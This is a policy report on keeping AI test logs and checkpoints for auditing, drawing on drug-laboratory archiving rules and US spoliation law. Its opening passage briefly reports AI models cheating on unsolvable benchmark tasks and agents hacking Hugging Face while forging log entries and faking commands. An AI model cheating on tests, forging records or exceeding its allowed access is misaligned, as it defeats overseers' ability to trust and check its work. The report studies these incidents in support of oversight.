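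Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made cheating easier to spot by building versions of common benchmarks that no model could solve honestly. Some leading models cheated on most of the tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more. Including a few such tasks in every capability test would help later auditors, who could check the logs of any that a model passed.

### What outsiders could check

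In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a commentary in *Science*, the security researcher Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for disclosing their incidents. But he writes that outside the companies, "there was no way to discover, reproduce, or verify what had happened."

He is nearly right about discovery. Hugging Face detected its attack but could not identify the attacker. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and neither had the Australian government. He is entirely right about reproduction, because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was inaccessible and the others ran in test environments that outsiders do not have.

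Wijk and colleagues partly addressed the problem of verification. They traced messages to the logs of the agents that wrote them, found forged entries and corrected the common account of the motive. The public would probably know none of this if OpenAI had published alone. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the report by Wijk and colleagues ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's to 37. But the researchers could not query OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI chose the dates, ran the searches that selected the logs and vouched that the logs were unredacted. No sealed copy from July existed for comparison. If an outsider had timestamped a hash of each log when the run ended, the researchers could have confirmed that nobody had edited the files before they received them. The hashes would not have shown which commands agents had faked during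 the runs.

Arnold and Llerena's list of questions that outsiders could not answer in July is a rough measure of progress. By the end of August, the public knew which models were involved, what they had been told to do, that they had received refusal training, and that similar behaviour had occurred before. The public still had only OpenAI's own account of how well it had secured the test and how well its response had worked.

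### Incidents that left no readable record

All of these cases are known because someone kept a log and someone else had a reason to read it. A developer that deletes its test logs every month will have no incidents to report from them, so it will look safer than Anthropic, which kept at least 141,006 runs and reported six of them. The number of incidents each company discloses is therefore a poor measure of its safety, and a public that punishes disclosure gives companies a reason to keep fewer logs.

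Which developers received a warning also affected which incidents came to light. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all had incidents in tests with Irregular, and Google had one too. A single faulty setup at that supplier accounts for much of the list of known incidents. A developer that used a different supplier, or ran all its tests itself, received no notice in late July and may not have looked for incidents.

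At the October hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that the company had not found any cases involving Australian government websites. A company without an archive could truthfully say the same, so an auditor would want to know which logs Anthropic had searched, how far back they went and what the search looked for.

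## How drug regulators make laboratories keep raw data and samples

The law requires laboratories to keep an indexed archive, so drug inspectors can usually find out which records a laboratory holds and how far back those records go. Regulators wrote these rules in the 1970s after finding that some laboratories' reports did not match the records behind them.

### Industrial Bio-Test

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other companies. According to a 1983 article in ToxicDocs, an online archive of industry papers, IBT ran 35 to 40% of US toxicology tests. One client was Syntex, the maker of the arthritis drug naproxen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved naproxen in March 1976. Syntex's application included a 22-month IBT study in rats, apparently the only long-term test of whether the drug caused cancer.

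That June, two FDA scientists, Adrian Gross and Manfred Hein, went to IBT and asked for every original record of the study. The U.S. Senate's *Preclinical and Clinical Testing by the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1977* (1977), the record of a hearing under Senator Edward Kennedy, reprints what they found. According to one record, rat 15 died on 26 October 1970, but technicians recorded its weight 13 times from the following February on. Rat 27 weighed 555 grams on 16 July 1971, 370 grams eleven days later and 590 grams two weeks after that.

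The study plan called for about 100 weighings, but IBT could produce records of only 32. It had no weights for the first eight weeks, yet its report gave averages for each of the first 13 weeks. After nine weeks, the untreated males averaged 429 grams in the surviving records but 364 in the report. IBT could not find its post-mortem notes for 86 of the 160 rats.

Gross and Hein thought that staff had probably failed to mark the rats properly and put them back in the wrong cages. They did not accuse anyone of inventing weights for dead rats. Philip Smith, an IBT assistant, later testified that a manager had made up body weights to fill gaps in the records of other studies. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 1983) reports that in October 1983 a federal judge convicted three former IBT officials of mail fraud and of lying to the government.

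Gross and Hein wrote that no reviewer at Syntex or the FDA could have noticed the problems with the weights by reading the report, which gave only group averages, without even a range. Most system cards present results in much the same way. The FDA still blamed Syntex for never auditing its contractor, IBT, where half a day had been enough to reveal serious faults.

Sources disagree about how much of IBT's work was invalid. OnePointe Solutions, a laboratory supplier, gives 618 of 867 audited studies, or 71%. Common Dreams' *"Poison Papers" Snapshot* (2017), an article by campaigners, cites a meeting transcript in which EPA accepted that over 80% of the test results were invalid. Both figures are second-hand, and neither is a rate of fraud. According to an EPA summary, reviewers checked reports against the raw data, but EPA presumed a study needed replacing if the pesticide company had chosen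 not to audit it. Some of the "invalid" studies may therefore never have been checked. An AI regulator could adopt the same default and treat a capability test as if it had never been run when its records have not survived.

Naproxen stayed on the market after the rat study was discredited. Syntex had to show that the drug was safe to get it approved, but after that the FDA had to make the case for withdrawing it, and Syntex could contest that case at a hearing. Naproxen was still on sale in March 1977, and the FDA did not expect results from a repeat study until late 1978. Gross told Kennedy that there was no evidence that the drug caused cancer, and it is still a common painkiller. Bad records can invalidate a test without showing that the product is dangerous. If an auditor found that the logs of a hacking test were worthless, someone would need the checkpoint to test the model again.

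The FDA also tried to find out which other products depended on IBT's work. IBT would not supply a complete list of its studies, and the agency had no legal power to demand one.

### What a laboratory must keep

The FDA published its Good Laboratory Practice rules, part 58 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in December 1978. The FDA traces the rules to inspections in the 1970s that found unreliable safety studies. Besides the IBT case, the FDA had recommended grand jury inquiries in two others, concerning the drug maker Searle and a firm called Biometrics. The EPA adopted similar rules for pesticides and toxic chemicals in 1983. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its own principles in 1981 and revised them in 1997. Its members accept one another's safety data if the laboratory followed these principles.

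Both US agencies define raw data to include worksheets, records, memoranda and notes that result from original observations and are "necessary for the reconstruction and evaluation of the report of that study". EPA also accepts exact copies. Because the definition depends on what a record is for, it can cover things that a list of file types would miss. For a capability test, it would probably include records such as the agents' messages in OpenAI's software cache.

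Staff must record data promptly, then date and sign each entry. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original legible and give a reason. Inspect's score-editing function works in nearly the same way.

The laboratory must also write a protocol before the study and document every later change with a signature, a date and a reason. Capability testers could do the same with their registered plans.

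A quality assurance unit, separate from the people running the study, inspects the work and checks the final report against the raw data. It also keeps a master schedule of every study at the laboratory, with the test substance, sponsor, start date and current status, so inspectors can get the kind of list that IBT refused to supply. If a developer kept a master schedule of its capability tests, including repeat runs, it would find it harder to run a test three times and report only the lowest score.

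After the study, the laboratory archives the raw data, protocol, final report and most specimens. The Code of Federal Regulations (2002) requires it to put a named person in charge of the archive, admit only authorised staff and index the contents for quick retrieval. The OECD principles call this person the archivist and require a record of everything that enters or leaves. In studies longer than four weeks, the laboratory must also keep a sample of each batch of the test substance.

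The FDA and EPA differ on how long laboratories must keep this material. LegalFix's *Retention of records* sets out the FDA's rule, which applies the shortest of several periods, including two years after the FDA approves the product and five years after the company submits the study. NOAA's *Retention of records* reproduces the EPA's pesticide rule, which applies the longest of its periods, including the time the company holds a permit that the study supports.

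Suppose a company submitted a study in January 2024 and received approval in January 2025. It could discard the records in January 2027 under the FDA's rule, but under the EPA's it would have to keep them until at least January 2029, and for as long as it held the product's permit.

A retention period of two years from release would outlast most of Anthropic's snapshots. But OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 was available for 40 months, so under that rule OpenAI could have deleted its test records 16 months before customers lost access. EPA's approach fits AI models better because the records last at least as long as the product does.

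If a laboratory closes, its archive goes to the company that paid for the study, and the laboratory must notify the FDA in writing, according to FindLaw's *Retention of records*. This preserves the records but gives them to the party that a bad finding would hurt most.

### How an inspector rebuilds a study

An inspector who wants to check a finished study can work through the archive roughly as Gross and Hein did:

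1. Choose the study from the master schedule and ask the archivist for its file. If the archivist can't find part of it, that is already a finding.
2. Compare the protocol and its amendments with what the staff did.
3. Follow individual animals from delivery to post-mortem, looking for impossible sequences such as a weight after a death.
4. Recalculate the averages in the report from the individual entries.
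5. Check the names and dates against other records, such as who was at work that day.

An auditor could check Anthropic's Firefox test the same way, by choosing it from a list of tests, asking for all 250 logs, following some attempts from the prompt to the score, and recounting the 131 full exploits. The fifth step is the hardest to fake because it relies on records that someone else made for another purpose. A second log kept outside the harness serves the same purpose.

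Rules written for paper records did not fit computers well, since overwriting a file leaves no crossed-out entry. In 1997, the FDA issued part 11 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers electronic records. It requires secure audit trails in which the computer records the date and time whenever someone creates, changes or deletes a record. The trail must not hide earlier values, and the laboratory must keep it at least as long as the record. In 2003, the FDA said it would not strictly enforce parts of these rules, including the audit trail requirement, though the older record-keeping rules still applied.

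Able Laboratories, a generic-drug maker, passed several FDA inspections before four inspectors arrived in May 2005 and uncovered large-scale falsification (Chromatography Online, 2025). The fraud centred on the software that controls chromatography, a method of separating and measuring the substances in a sample. Electronic originals matter because paper printouts can show the final result without the failed attempts before it. For the same reason, an auditor of a capability test should ask for the raw logs and their change history, rather than an export that the developer has prepared.

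### Samples that the sponsor does not keep

Records can't show what was in a tablet. This limitation matters most for generic drugs, whose makers usually don't repeat the brand-name drug's large clinical trials. Instead, they run a bioequivalence study, in which volunteers take the generic and the brand-name drug at different times and a laboratory compares how much of each reaches the blood and how fast.

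This made it easy for a company to cheat by putting the brand-name drug in its own capsules, so that the laboratory compared the brand with itself. In 1989, the generic manufacturer Vitarine admitted doing this with Dyazide, a blood-pressure drug. Other companies had bribed FDA reviewers. FDA's *Retention of Bioavailability and Bioequivalence Testing Samples* (1993), the final rule that followed, confirms that the agency had found disguised brand-name products in several studies.

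The rule, in sections 320.38 and 320.63 of title 21, requires whoever carries out the study to keep samples of both drugs. If a company hires an outside laboratory, the laboratory must keep them. Manufacturers objected that they were better equipped to store the samples, but the FDA refused to let them do so because a manufacturer could swap or alter the samples.

The sponsor sends batches of both the generic and the brand-name drug. The testing site chooses at random which containers to use for the volunteers and keeps the rest in their original packaging. If the sponsor separated the samples itself, it could send brand-name capsules in place of the generic for the volunteers and real generics for storage, and a later inspection would find nothing wrong. Random selection prevents this because the sponsor doesn't know which containers the site will keep.

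The site must keep enough of each drug to run all the routine quality tests in the application five times. The FDA's *Handling and Retention of BA and BE Testing Samples* (2004) treats 300 tablets or capsules of each drug as sufficient. For some other products, the agency has since said it would accept three units of each drug from every shipment, according to RAPS's *FDA trims reserve testing quantity requirements*. The site must store the samples in a separate area with restricted access for at least five years after approval, or five years after the study if the FDA doesn't approve the drug.

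Companies complained that the tablets would be past their expiry dates by then. The FDA replied that it didn't need the drug to still work. Generic and brand-name tablets contain different binders and fillers, so a laboratory can identify even an old tablet. The agency estimated the total cost at about $100,000 a year for some 360 applications, or less than $300 each.

The three archiving rules differ on who has control:

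| What is kept | Who keeps it | For how long | If the keeper closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data from animal studies, FDA | The laboratory | The shortest of several periods | It goes to the sponsor |
| Raw data from pesticide studies, EPA | The laboratory | The longest of several periods | It goes to the sponsor |
| Samples from bioequivalence studies, FDA | The testing site, or a store it hires | Five years after approval | They go to an independent third party |

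The rule is weaker if the sponsor runs the study itself, because it then keeps its own samples. AI developers likewise run most of the dangerous-capability tests in system cards themselves. To get the same protection as a generic-drug study, a developer would have to give an outsider part of the testing and the job of keeping the evidence.

Laboratories also often break the rule. FDA's *Retention Samples* lists missing samples among the most common findings at testing sites, and the 2004 guidance reports that many sites send the samples back to the sponsor. *Overview of Reserve Samples* (Yeh, 2022) describes a sponsor that told a site to keep samples from the first two shipments of a study but not the third. The FDA could not confirm what the volunteers had received from the third shipment until leftover drug turned up in a storage facility. In another of its cases, records of how blood samples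 were handled were missing or inconsistent, and the FDA rejected some of the measurements.

### What old batches showed about heparin

Heparin is a blood thinner that manufacturers extract from pig intestines. In the winter of 2007–08, patients in the United States, many of them on dialysis, had sudden allergic-type reactions. Some died, although it was often unclear whether heparin was the cause. Suspicion fell on heparin sold by Baxter, whose active ingredient came from a plant in Changzhou, China. The heparin had passed the standard quality tests.

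In March 2008, the FDA identified oversulfated chondroitin sulfate as a contaminant in suspect batches of heparin. This chemically altered form of a cheap substance found in cartilage behaves enough like heparin to pass the routine tests. Chemists found it with more discriminating methods, including nuclear magnetic resonance, that the official standard did not then require.

They could do this because some of the suspect heparin still existed, along with unaffected batches for comparison. Investigators from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention then checked which batch each patient had received. Of the 54 reactions for which they knew the batch, 52 were in patients who had received contaminated heparin. Much of the material was leftover stock in clinics rather than samples kept because a rule required it, so the investigation depended partly on luck.

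The heparin contamination is the closest parallel in drug regulation to an AI capability discovered after release. The original tests may have been carried out correctly and still missed the contamination, which chemists found only by applying a newer method to old material. The unaffected batches served the same purpose as a control model in a re-test. The batch numbers were just as important, because without them the chemists could have shown that some heparin was contaminated but not that the injured patients had received it. Most AI providers don't give customers an equivalent number that links an answer to the exact model version that produced it.

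### Studies thrown out, and whether the rules deter fraud

Inspectors of bioequivalence laboratories have voided many studies. In 2015, the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending about 700 forms and strengths of medicines tested by GVK Biosciences in Hyderabad, India, after inspectors found that staff had manipulated volunteers' heart tracings over at least five years. More than 300 other products stayed on sale because their makers had enough evidence from other sources. In December 2023, the agency recommended suspending many more generics tested by Synapse Labs in Pune, after inspectors found irregularities in its data, documents and computer systems.

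At Semler Research Centre in Bangalore, FDA inspectors reported in 2016 that employees had switched volunteers' blood samples, according to *Secrets And Lies* (2016), an account by the software vendor Labii. Reserve tablets could not have exposed this fraud because it took place after the volunteers had swallowed the drugs. Similarly, a sealed checkpoint can't show that the tester changed a score after running the test.

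Keeping records doesn't guarantee that regulators will act on them. In May 2010, FDA agents went to the Houston office of Cetero Research to investigate a former employee's claim that the company had tampered with test data. Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market* reports that the lead agent had visited many times in the previous decade for routine inspections. In 2011, the FDA announced that several years' worth of Cetero's studies were potentially worthless. When the article appeared, the FDA had neither withdrawn any of the drugs involved nor named them.

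The evidence that the rules deter fraud is poor. By 1991, over a decade after the FDA's rules and eight years after EPA's own, EPA was investigating another testing company, Craven Laboratories, for falsified pesticide data. ENSSER, a group of scientists critical of industry testing, argues that Good Laboratory Practice does not guarantee a study's scientific quality. Chromatography Online describes data falsification as still prevalent twenty years after the Able case. But these examples don't show that the rules are ineffective, because nobody knows how many frauds they prevented. Rogers's *Data Integrity in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2019) analyses FDA inspections and warning letters from 2007 to 2018, but these cover only violations that inspectors found.

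The case that archives help detect problems is stronger. Inspectors at Cetero knew where to look because of a tip, as Anthropic did because of OpenAI's announcement. An archive makes such a tip much more useful, because someone can check it against records made at the time. Developers would therefore get more from an archive if they also protected employees who report problems with a test.

### How far the comparison holds for a model

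In some ways, a checkpoint is easier to preserve than a tablet. It doesn't decay, so the argument about expired samples doesn't apply, although the software and hardware needed to run the model do go out of date. Every copy is exact, so an auditor doesn't need 300 of them, and a hash can replace the chemical analysis used to tell two products apart.

The rule that the tester keeps the sample is harder to transfer, because someone who steals a checkpoint has the entire product and can make unlimited copies, not just a few hundred reserve tablets. But an outside evaluator can make a swap detectable without holding the weights if it keeps its own logs, the checkpoint's hash and a small set of the model's answers. When the developer archives the checkpoint, the evaluator can watch the model answer a random selection of the same prompts. If the new answers differ from the saved ones by more than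 the usual variation, the developer may have archived a different model from the one it supplied for testing. This follows the logic of random selection, because the developer doesn't know in advance which answers it will have to reproduce.

Drug regulators also have a settled standard to apply when they re-examine a sample. For most generics, the FDA requires the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's average blood levels to the brand's to lie between 80% and 125%. No such standard exists for whether a model can develop a new cyberattack, and re-tests with better harnesses may give a different answer each year.

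This only partly weakens the analogy, because the FDA mostly uses reserve samples to check that the volunteers took the product named in the application. It doesn't plan to repeat the routine quality tests on them, and it repeats the bioequivalence study only if necessary. The equivalent check for a model is whether the developer tested the version it sells. A regulator could require that check now, even without agreement on how to measure hacking ability.

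The FDA can also enforce its requests for samples by refusing or withdrawing approval if a company or its laboratory won't hand them over. An AI regulator without a similar power would need another penalty for developers that refuse.

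## Lawsuits, destroyed evidence and the incentive to keep less

A person harmed by a model can sue its developer and demand the test records, but can't inspect the developer the way the FDA inspects a laboratory. By the time of the lawsuit, the records may be gone. The law on lost evidence determines whether the developer faces legal consequences for the loss, so it influences which records developers keep.

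### What a court can demand

In the United States, each side in a civil suit gets much of its evidence through discovery, the stage before trial in which it can make the other side hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The material must be relevant and proportional to the needs of the case, so a judge weighs its likely value against the burden of producing it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times' AI Tool Logs* (2025) describes a judge using both limits to deny OpenAI the logs of an AI tool that the newspaper uses. A party has to produce only what it possesses or controls, so if an outside evaluator held the only logs of a test, the plaintiff would probably have to subpoena the evaluator.

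Discovery would achieve little if a company could destroy its records as soon as it heard of a complaint. US courts therefore require a party to preserve relevant material once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, which may be months before anyone files one. Companies usually respond with a litigation hold, in which lawyers tell staff to stop deleting relevant material and engineers switch off any automatic deletion that would affect it. Spoliation is the legal term for destroying or losing evidence covered by this duty.

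Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what federal courts can do about lost electronic records. Grimm (2015), a federal judge, notes that the rule does not itself create a duty to preserve anything. e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* reproduces its text with the drafting committee's notes. A judge works through these questions:

1. Did the party have a duty to preserve the information when it lost it? If not, the rule does not apply.
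2. Did the party fail to take reasonable steps? The rule does not demand perfection, and the judge considers cost and the party's resources.
3. Can the party restore the information, or can the other side get it elsewhere? If so, the judge should take no further measures.
4. Did the loss harm the other side's case? If so, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as excluding a piece of evidence or letting the jury hear about the loss.
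5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information in the lawsuit? Only then may the judge presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against the party.

A judge who finds intent does not need a separate finding of harm. Even gross carelessness is not enough for the harshest sanctions. The committee reasoned that records lost by accident might just as easily have helped the party that lost them.

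Model weights are electronic records too, and they are harder to replace than logs. A developer that lost its logs but kept the checkpoint and the harness could rerun the test, and a judge might accept the new runs as a partial substitute. Nothing can replace a deleted checkpoint, because retraining the model would produce different weights.

### Logs deleted after 90 days

Suppose a developer finishes testing a model's hacking ability on 1 March, releases the model on 1 April and deletes the test logs on 30 May under a standing 90-day policy. In December, someone uses the model to break into a hospital's network. The hospital sues the following May, claims that the testing was careless, and asks for the logs.

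The developer would probably face no sanction, because a judge would stop at the first question. When the developer deleted the logs, nobody had attacked the hospital or threatened to sue. In its notes, the committee warns judges against hindsight and tells them to ask how far the party was on notice that a suit was likely and that the information would be relevant. The hospital could argue that a company that tests for dangerous abilities always expects lawsuits. The judge would probably find this argument too general, since accepting it would oblige the developer to keep almost everything indefinitely.

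Other facts could change the result:

| Added fact | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The attack happens in April, and on 10 May the hospital threatens to sue | The duty to preserve starts 20 days before the deletion. If the developer leaves the timer running, the judge can order measures to repair the hospital's case |
| The same threat, but an outside evaluator has a full copy of the logs | No sanction, because the copy replaces what the developer lost |
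| The same threat, and a manager writes that the timer will solve the problem | The message is evidence of intent, so the judge may tell the jury to presume that the logs were damaging |
| In April, staff discover that the test missed an ability, and the developer cuts its retention period from a year to 90 days | The hospital can argue that the developer already expected a suit and changed the policy to get rid of the evidence |
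| A statute required the developer to keep the logs for longer | The developer may owe a penalty under the statute, but breaking it does not by itself prove a breach of the duty to the hospital |

Rule 37(e) applies only in federal courts. State courts follow their own rules, and according to the committee's notes, Rule 37(e) does not prevent a party from suing over the destruction itself where state law allows it.

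Unfortunately, a developer that wants to minimise its legal exposure can learn from this example that the safest time to delete a log is before anyone has a reason to ask for it.

### Routine deletion and obstruction

Deleting records under a policy can also be a crime. The best-known case involves the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), published by Justia, describes what happened. On 9 October 2001, an Andersen lawyer noted that an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was "highly probable". The next day, a partner told 89 employees that if they destroyed something under the normal policy and a lawsuit was filed a day later, "that's great". Employees shredded heavily from 23 October, although the firm's policy forbade destroying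 related information when litigation was threatened. The shredding stopped on 9 November, the day after the SEC served a subpoena.

A jury convicted Andersen of corruptly persuading its staff to withhold documents from an official proceeding. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because the trial judge had told jurors they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed it was acting lawfully. The Court did not decide that Andersen had behaved properly. It said a manager may ordinarily tell staff to follow a valid retention policy, even one designed partly to keep information from the government. To be guilty of the crime, a person must know they are doing wrong and have a particular proceeding in mind.

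Congress had meanwhile passed a broader law in 2002, section 1519 of title 18 of the US Code. It sets a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for anyone who knowingly destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation or the work of a federal agency. It also covers destruction in contemplation of such a matter, so the agency need not have opened an investigation. It doesn't cover evidence that matters only to a private lawsuit.

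The developer in the example is fairly safe under both laws if it set the 90-day limit in advance and applies it to every log. A manager who deletes one log because a federal agency might ask for it is at serious legal risk, even if the log was due for deletion the next day.

### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The longest dispute over preserving AI records arose from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other news organisations joined. They wanted ChatGPT's output logs to see how often it reproduced their articles.

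In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all its logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI did not say that it would. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required deletion. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's appeal. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used the model to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

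The order lasted about four and a half months. The parties agreed to end it as of 26 September, on terms recorded in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue saving chats from accounts linked to web domains that the news organisations had named. The agreement left both sides' obligations under Rule 37(e) unchanged.

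The parties then fought over how much of the surviving data OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI (2025) argued that producing 20 million chats was disproportionate to the needs of the case. Stein upheld the order to produce them in January 2026, rejecting OpenAI's request to search the sample itself and produce only some of it, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

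In July, the news organisations asked for sanctions under both halves of Rule 37(e). The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) asks the court to limit OpenAI's arguments because the company failed to preserve logs, a sanction that requires only a finding of harm. It also asks the court to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of logs, and one of its arguments for this relies on the half of the rule that requires intent. Crane-Newman reports in *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI* that the motion relies on an OpenAI employee's testimony in April, although the public version redacts what he admitted. Crane-Newman's employer, the New York Daily News, is one of the plaintiffs.

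In a letter quoted by MediaPost, the news organisations accuse OpenAI of destroying nearly all of its API logs, plus billions of ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted or had set the service not to save. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI opposed the sanctions motion in August and denied violating the preservation order. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) adds that OpenAI believes the complaints distort routine practice.

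In this case, unlike in the 90-day example, OpenAI went on deleting chats after the plaintiffs had sued, and it took the plaintiffs more than sixteen months to get an order that covered those chats. The dispute was also about what OpenAI's models wrote for users, not how the company tested them. A litigation hold for a copyright case probably wouldn't stop a developer from deleting the logs of a hacking test, because nobody could expect those logs to matter in the case.

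### Deleted datasets and legal privilege

A group of authors in the same consolidated litigation sought evidence about two collections of books, Books1 and Books2, that OpenAI had used in training and deleted in 2022. OpenAI first said it had deleted them because it no longer used them, but later claimed its reasons were privileged as confidential legal advice. In November 2025, Wang ruled that the company could not offer a reason and then call the same reason privileged, and ordered it to produce internal messages with its lawyers about the deletion. OpenAI said it would appeal.

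The ruling matters for test records because a developer accused of spoliation will usually want to explain why it deleted them. If it relies on an innocent explanation, it may have to show the other side the discussion behind the deletion.

Developers might also ask their lawyers to commission a dangerous-capability test, hoping that privilege will cover the results, but this is unlikely to work well. Privilege protects legal advice but not the underlying facts, and the related protection for material prepared for a lawsuit is weak if the company would have produced the same material anyway. For roughly that reason, a federal court in 2020 made the bank Capital One hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach. A developer that tests every model before release would find it hard to claim that it ran the tests for a lawsuit.

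Evidence can also disappear from a developer's systems after the other side has found it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, by Cen, Ismael and Zheng, describes how OpenAI let the news organisations search its training data on two virtual machines. After the plaintiffs had spent more than 150 hours searching, all their programs and results on one machine disappeared. They blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI said the plaintiffs had mishandled the machine. Either way, an auditor working on a developer's premises should keep a separate copy of its notes and results.

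### How developers resist disclosure

Cen and colleagues group the objections that companies raise in court into two kinds. The first is that the plaintiff does not need the evidence, because a general description is enough, published studies already show that the system works, or a human made the real decision. The second is that producing the evidence would expose trade secrets, harm users' privacy, or be expensive.

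Together these can require a plaintiff to show that the evidence matters before seeing it, which the plaintiff can't do without seeing it. Someone who suspects weak elicitation is in this position. The system card reports that the model failed the test, and only the logs could show that the harness cut it off too early.

Courts have disagreed about whether defendants can examine the source code of software used as evidence against them. TrueAllele is a program that estimates how likely it is that a DNA sample came from a particular person. In 2015, a California court refused a defendant access to its source code, ruling that the published method and studies were enough. In 2021, a New Jersey court allowed access, noting that the program's own developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies supporting it. An audit of a similar program had also revealed an undocumented design choice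 that tended to overstate guilt. System cards have the same weakness as those studies, since the developer runs most of the tests and writes up the results.

Routine deletion can destroy the evidence needed to resolve such a dispute before it starts. In a Canadian case about a visa refusal, the immigration department had used software that displayed applicants' details in spreadsheets and deleted the spreadsheets every day. The applicant never saw the spreadsheet the officer had used.

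Objections about cost deserve more careful consideration when the archive is very large. In the early 2000s, a plaintiff in an employment case against the bank UBS sought old emails that were expensive to recover from backup tapes. The court first had a sample restored to estimate how useful the rest would be, then made the plaintiff pay part of the bill. The same approach would suit OpenAI's 50 petabytes of test and training records, which cost far more to read than to store.

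Cen and colleagues propose a test for judges. The judge first asks whether the plaintiff lacks the evidence to prove the claim and could prove it with the developer's level of access. If so, the judge compares two ratios:

(benefit of the requested access) / (risk of the requested access) ≥ (benefit of the minimum access) / (risk of the minimum access)

The benefit is what the plaintiff would have to spend to get equivalent access independently, and the risk is the developer's expected financial loss. The minimum access is the least that would reproduce the alleged harm. The developer may then offer an alternative that serves the plaintiff equally well.

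Suppose the minimum is supervised testing through an API, with a benefit of $2 million and a risk of $100,000, a ratio of 20. Handing over the weights might have a benefit of $500 million, the cost of training a similar model, and a 5% chance of a leak that costs the developer $2 billion. The risk is then $100 million and the ratio is 5, so the request fails. If the plaintiff's expert could use the weights only on the developer's premises and the chance of a leak fell to 0.5%, the ratio would be 50 and the request would pass.

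These invented figures also show two flaws in the test. The benefit depends mostly on the model's training cost, which has little bearing on whether its weights would help prove the case. The risk counts only the developer's losses, but a leaked model that can write exploits would mainly endanger other people. A judge deciding on access to a dangerous checkpoint would need to count that danger too.

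### Safety tests as evidence

Lawsuits and official inquiries have begun to cover how AI companies test their models. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They allege that the company compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to beat a competitor. If the case depends on that claim, the test schedule and the record of skipped tests will matter as much as any score. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots for harm to children. The FTC issued the orders for a study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law, but a company that destroyed records to obstruct the study would risk prosecution under section 1519.

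OpenAI also faces suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, where an attacker killed eight people in February 2026. The plaintiffs, including the province of British Columbia, claim that OpenAI was negligent because it closed the attacker's account in June 2025 without telling the police. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California refused to keep most of the attacker's ChatGPT conversations secret, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She allowed OpenAI to redact only one name and operational instructions for making explosives or other weapons. A court could treat the logs of a hacking test the same way, publishing the model's reasoning and withholding the working exploit.

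Some plaintiffs now ask courts to protect evidence earlier. Apple is suing OpenAI for allegedly using former Apple employees to obtain secret information. In October 2026, the judge sped up part of the discovery and called Apple's worries about preserving some evidence "well-taken" (Schliep, 2026, *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*).

### Why liability could mean fewer records

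Companies have good reason to fear that their internal records will be used against them in court. Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* describes internal emails that became public in the Times case in September 2026. In one, the head of ChatGPT wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from OpenAI's products. One privacy expert expects such admissions to destroy a central part of the company's defence. The equivalent for a safety team would be a message saying "we ran out of time on the bio tests". Employees who read about the emails may put less in writing.

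A rough calculation shows when a developer that cared only about lawsuits would delete its logs. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the logs of a test contain a warning that staff missed, which would add $100 million to the damages in a lawsuit. Clean logs would save the developer $10 million by showing that it had been careful. If it keeps the logs without knowing what they contain, it expects each lawsuit to cost an extra

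0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = $12 million.

Rule 37(e) imposes no penalty for deleting the logs early, so the developer deletes them. If clean logs saved $30 million instead, the expected gain from deleting would be 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 30 = −$4 million, and the developer would keep them. The decision therefore depends on how much good records would protect the company as well as how much bad ones would hurt it.

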